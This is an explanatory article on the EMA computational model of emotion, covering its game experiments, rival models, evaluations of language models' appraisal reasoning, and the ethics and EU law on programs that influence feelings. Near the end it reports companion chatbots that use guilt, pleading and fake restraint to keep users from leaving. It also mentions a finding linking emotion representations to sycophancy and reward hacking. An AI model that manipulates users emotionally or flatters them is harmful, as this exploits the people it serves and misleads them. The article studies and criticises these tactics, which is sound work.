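Of the coping strategies tested, distancing fit EMA's predictions best. Players who were losing came to care less about winning, as EMA predicts, especially the third who had cared most at the start. Players who were winning came to care more, mainly those who had cared least. EMA had no rule for this second change, because it treats distancing as a response to negative emotions. Resignation followed a similar pattern, with players reporting less effort as they lost and more as they won, but the evidence was weaker (p ≈ 0.08).

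The differences between keen and indifferent players may be partly due to regression to the mean, in which people who give a very high or very low rating tend to give a less extreme one next time. If losing also makes everyone a little less interested and winning makes everyone a little more interested, keen losers will show a large drop and indifferent winners a large rise. In the other two groups, the two effects will roughly cancel out. The researchers found this pattern but attributed it to differences in optimism.

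EMA predicted that wishful thinking would lead the players who most wanted to win to overestimate their chances when they were losing, but they did not. If anything they were more pessimistic than the others, although the correlation of −0.23 was not statistically significant. Among players who were winning, those who most wanted to win were clearly more optimistic (a correlation of 0.46), which EMA had not predicted. The researchers suggest that losing may have been too obvious to deny, for example when a player had lost three of his four ships. The game may therefore have been a poor test of wishful thinking.

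### Do equal appraisals produce equal emotions?

If emotions depend only on appraisals, two very different situations should feel the same whenever people appraise them in the same way. *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis* (Gratch, Cheng and Marsella, 2015) tested this with Battleship and a computer game called MouseWars. In MouseWars, players take turns spinning a wheel to move a mouse towards their own goal, and they can improve their odds by rapidly clicking a key. MouseWars takes more physical effort and less thought than Battleship, but players win both games through a series of small successes.

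Forty-nine people played Battleship and 78 played MouseWars, with no money at stake. The researchers rigged both games so that each player started level, took the lead and then fell back to level. EMA, with coping switched off, predicted that hope and joy would rise and then return to where they began. The average changes, on a 100-point scale, were:

| | Taking the lead | Losing the lead | Net change |
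|---|---|---|---|
| Hope, Battleship | +10.3 | −15.9 | −5.6 |
| Joy, Battleship | +7.6 | −11.1 | −3.5 |
| Hope, MouseWars | +8.2 | −8.5 | −0.3 |
| Joy, MouseWars | +11.9 | −7.4 | +4.6 |

In both games, both emotions rose and fell as predicted, though two of the changes in joy narrowly missed statistical significance. None of the net changes was significant, but with samples this small, the study could have missed a modest difference.

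Joy rose well before anyone had won. EMA can explain this because it values each small success by how much it improves the chance of winning. But the simple expected utility equation for joy predicts the same rise without any smaller goals, so the result doesn't settle the question that the 2009 experiment left open.

The result is harder to interpret because the players appraised the two objectively equal situations differently. When they were level for the second time, Battleship players thought they were less likely to win than at the start (56% rather than 62%), but winning mattered more to them (75 rather than 59 out of 100). MouseWars players changed in the same directions, although their drop in confidence was not significant.

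Gratch and colleagues suggest that the two changes may have cancelled each other out. Multiplying the averages gives a rough check. In MouseWars, the product of probability and importance is almost the same at the two points, as it should be if they are right. In Battleship, the product rises by about 15%, so hope should have risen a little, but average hope fell.

Even if the predictions had matched perfectly, the experiment would have tested only a small part of appraisal theory. The researchers changed the players' chances of winning and compared people who cared more or less about the result, and they acknowledge that probability and importance alone might explain what they found. To test the rest of the theory, they would also have to vary appraisals such as control and blame, which EMA uses to distinguish anger from sadness and to choose how a character copes.

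## Emotion models after EMA and the dispute over influencing feelings

Researchers have written many computer models of emotion since the early 2000s but have rarely built on one another's work. Most went back to the psychological theories and started again, as Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues observed in *Computational Modeling of Emotion* (2013), a review that Gratch co-wrote. EMA's influence on later programs is therefore hard to trace, though the places where other researchers made different choices are easier to see.

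### EMA among other models of emotion

ALMA, which Gebhard presented in 2005, leaves much of the appraisal to the scenario writer. According to Marsella and colleagues, the writer might specify that Valerie would find an attack by Sven undesirable. EMA would derive this from Valerie's goals, an approach that suits open-ended training. ALMA gives the writer more direct control over each character.

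WASABI, which Becker-Asano and Wachsmuth described in 2008, bases its appraisal process on Scherer's sequence of checks, whose order Marsella and Gratch consider unnecessary. It represents a character's emotional state as a point in a three-dimensional space of pleasure, arousal and dominance. Animators can easily translate this point into movement, for example by making gestures larger as arousal rises, but it does not show what the character is pleased or upset about. In EMA, each emotion stays linked to the event that caused it, and only the mood is not about anything in particular.

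Ojha, Vitale and Williams (2020), in *EEGS*, address the problem of conflicting emotions. EMA lets the strongest relevant emotion guide the character, whereas EEGS (Ethical Emotion Generation System) chooses a socially acceptable one, using ethical standards it develops through its interactions. This might suit a household robot, but it would spoil a character like the platoon sergeant, whose self-serving anger the trainee has to learn to recognise.

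Psychologists received EMA less warmly than computer scientists did. Broekens (2009), in *Modeling the Experience of Emotion*, praised Gratch and Marsella for faithfully turning their theory into a program. Broekens argued that the output of a faithful model can be treated as the theory's predictions, and that psychologists should revise the theory when those predictions fail. EMA's wrong prediction about sadness is the kind of result Broekens had in mind. But the 2008 edition of the *Handbook of Emotions*, the standard reference work, cited none of the main results in affective computing, and Reisenzein and colleagues were still complaining of such neglect in 2013.

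One handbook is a crude measure, and Scherer, a leading theorist, has since co-written a study of emotional reasoning in language models with Gratch and Gratch's doctoral student Ala Tak.

### From EMA to language models

Large language models can answer questions about emotion without being given appraisal rules. Tak and Gratch (2023), in *Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two studies designed for people. In the first, the models read 35 autobiographical stories, rated each situation on appraisals such as responsibility and control, and named up to four emotions. Their answers agreed fairly well with those of the people who had lived through the events. At least one emotion word matched exactly in 80% of the stories for GPT-3.5 and 77% for GPT-4, but the first word alone matched in only 43% and 37%.

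The second study used a game in which the first player to flip four heads wins. The prompts placed the models in the position of a player who was ahead, behind or finished, with different amounts of money at stake, and the models predicted the strength of each emotion poorly. They also failed to predict how people's interest in winning changes as they do better or worse in the game, which EMA partly explains as distancing.

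Some of these errors occurred because the models misread the question and gave odd estimates of the chance of winning games that were already over. When Tak and Gratch added a reminder that the game had ended and asked the models not to give evasive answers such as 50, GPT-4 predicted the change in interest much better than GPT-3.5 did. Both models are long out of date, but the result shows a difficulty with the question in the title. A model of emotion in EMA's sense makes a definite prediction about a situation. If a language model's prediction depends on how the researcher words the prompt, it is hard to say what theory the model represents.

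In *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory*, Yongsatianchot, Torshizi and Marsella (2023) gave three OpenAI models the stress questionnaire that Gratch and Marsella had used to test EMA in 2004. The models' appraisals and coping changed much as people's do as each episode unfolded, but their answers did not vary as expected with how controllable or changeable the situations were. EMA, whose coping rules were built around control, had done better on that dimension.

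In 2026 Thejll-Madsen, Yongsatianchot and Marsella followed this with a framework for evaluating language models through appraisal theory. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), a study from Pennsylvania State University, cites their work among the evidence that language models reproduce the links between appraisals and emotions that the theory predicts.

*CAREBench*, by Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed of these evaluations. It cites the 2009 EMA article as one of two sources for its view of emotion as a chain of steps. A thousand people described a recent emotional event, explained how they saw it, rated it on 22 appraisal scales and chose the emotions they had felt. Five strangers then read each of 500 of the stories and guessed the writer's answers, and six language models did the same.

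The table compares the strangers with two of the strongest models. The emotion scores combine the share of chosen labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that were chosen. A perfect score is 1.

| | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Negative emotions, averaged by story | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
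| Positive emotions, averaged by story | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
| Positive emotions, all labels pooled | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.517 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that models match or beat human observers on several tasks but have trouble with positive emotions. The last two rows suggest that this weakness depends partly on the scoring. The models do clearly worse than people when every story counts equally, but about as well when all the labels are pooled. The human observers were also strangers working from a short text, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the models would do against a friend or a therapist.

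The models did worst on certainty, control and accountability (who is responsible). *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) found a similar weakness. All the models it tested could link emotions to whether events helped or hindered a person's goals, but they struggled to link emotions reliably to who was to blame. EMA has explicit rules for control and blame.

### Finding out why a model gave its answer

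If EMA makes Dr. Tom angry, a programmer can look up the reason in the appraisal frame, then change a value there and rerun the program to see whether that value mattered. Readable rules also make errors easier to find. When EMA mispredicted sadness, Gratch and Marsella could identify the rule at fault.

A language model has no such record. It can write an explanation, but the explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. In *CAREBench*, models rated appraisals more accurately after reading the storyteller's own explanation of the event. Most did worse when given a model-written explanation, and GPT-5.2's score for negative emotions fell by about 0.10. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models' explanations tended to exaggerate the emotion.

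Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity inside the model and alter them to see what changes. *Too Categorical to be Human* summarises several such experiments. Tak, Gratch and colleagues (2025) located emotion information in particular layers of language models, and found that altering the internal representations of appraisals changed the emotion a model inferred. This is good evidence that something like appraisal contributes to the answer, though it doesn't show that the model combines appraisals the way EMA does. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that emotion representations also affect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning a high score without properly doing the task), so these representations can evidently matter even when nobody has asked the model about emotion.

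*Too Categorical to be Human* compares how eight language models and 72 people rated 270 situations, covering 15 emotions, on 17 appraisal scales. The models' ratings separated the emotions more sharply than people's did and varied less within each emotion. Ratings also agreed more closely between models than between groups of people. A language model may therefore capture typical anger well but miss many of the ways in which people get angry. EMA allows even less variety, since it has only one pattern for anger.

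### Simulating, inferring and changing emotions

Programs can simulate an emotion in a character, as EMA does. They can also infer what a real person is feeling, as Conati's 2002 tutoring model did from a student's actions, or try to change what a person feels or does.

Gratch and Marsella had this last use in mind early on. In the introduction to their 2004 article, they wrote that a better understanding of emotion would benefit applications that try to shape human behaviour, such as psychotherapy, tutoring and marketing. One of their psychotherapy examples was Marsella's own *Carmen's Bright IDEAS*. In their later review with Petta, they noted that emotional displays can provoke reactions that people find hard to suppress and may not notice. They presented this mainly as an opportunity, for instance to motivate students, and paid more attention to what such displays could achieve than to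 when using them would be acceptable.

De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) tested the effect in a negotiation, reported in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*. They had 150 people, nearly all students, sell a consignment of mobile phones to an agent they knew was a computer. The agent made everyone the same sequence of offers, but after some of the participant's offers it expressed anger, happiness or no emotion, in text or on an animated face. The researchers excluded 24 people who settled early and measured how far the others lowered their demands over six rounds.

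Participants gave up an average of 151 points to the angry agent, 100 to the neutral one and 48 to the happy one. Only the difference between anger and happiness was statistically significant, so the experiment can't establish whether anger increased concessions, happiness reduced them, or both. Text and faces had similar effects.

The agents followed a script instead of using EMA, and they did not infer the participants' feelings. They would have shown anger even at a generous offer, which de Melo and colleagues point out makes no sense in appraisal theory. A program can apparently influence people through emotional displays without modelling anyone's emotions.

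De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that designers might be tempted to make agents permanently angry, but warn that this could damage a lasting relationship. Anger can also backfire sooner, when people attach moral significance to what they are negotiating over. In such negotiations, Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014) found in *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, displays of anger made people concede less and displays of sadness made them concede more.

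### Whether programs should influence feelings

Some critics object that a program's emotional displays have no feeling behind them. Gratch and Marsella opened their 2004 article with a remark by the philosopher John Searle: "You don't get emotions by manipulating 0s and 1s." Reisenzein and colleagues reply that a program can have states that function as emotions do, and say they do not claim that current programs consciously feel anything. This is a reasonable defence of EMA as a scientific model, but a weaker answer to the worry about influence. De Melo's participants knew the agent was a computer and still responded to its mood, so telling people they are talking to a machine may not be enough to protect them.

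The charge of exploitation has stronger evidence. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion chatbots do when a user says goodbye. They used GPT-4o to play the user and collected 200 replies from each of six apps. Five of the apps tried to keep the user talking in 37.4% of their replies overall, by using guilt, pleading, hinting at something the user would miss, or pretending to physically restrain the user. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this.

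They then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot. After a plain goodbye, people stayed an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Some of that increase is almost automatic, because the reply invites the user to ask what the thing is. But all five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye, and the researchers traced the effect to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Among people who kept talking after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

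The study does not establish whether the companies designed these replies or the language models learned them in training, and it does not link the apps to EMA. Flourish's record suggests that a companion app can operate without such tactics, so the findings are an argument against particular products more than against emotional software in general.

De Freitas and colleagues also cite their own earlier finding that AI companions can relieve loneliness because users feel heard. This is probably the best argument for using such systems in therapy. The case for training is less well supported. Broekens hoped that more believable characters would better prepare trainees for real situations, but nobody appears to have measured this for EMA. For research, Reisenzein and colleagues argue that trying to build a mental process is one of the best ways to understand it, a benefit that doesn't depend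 on customers using the result.

Therapy also depends on judging people's situations correctly. In *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs*, Gratch's student Tak (2025) reports tests of GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 on 5,636 descriptions of emotional experiences in English, French and German. The models predicted many emotions well but were close to random on appraisals of control and power. They appraised situations as an agreeable person who felt powerless and dissatisfied might. Tak worries that a chatbot with this bias could reinforce a vulnerable person's sense of helplessness, though the tests involved no patients. The newer models in *CAREBench* compare well with human observers on appraisals overall, which partly answers this concern, but control is still among their weakest points.

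### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A separate ban covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites unreliable inference as one reason for this ban, noting that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

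These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition in other settings, but the proposal left the bans in place.

The Commission's guidelines limit the ban on inferring emotions to biometric data such as faces and voices. An employer may not use a webcam to judge whether staff are frustrated, but the ban does not cover software that draws the same conclusion from the wording of their emails. The ban would not cover EMA either, because EMA calculates the emotions of a fictional character. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

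The ban on manipulation might apply to companion chatbots, but a regulator would have to show significant harm, and eighty extra seconds of conversation probably would not qualify. A regulator would have a stronger case against an app that used the same tactics night after night on a lonely teenager.
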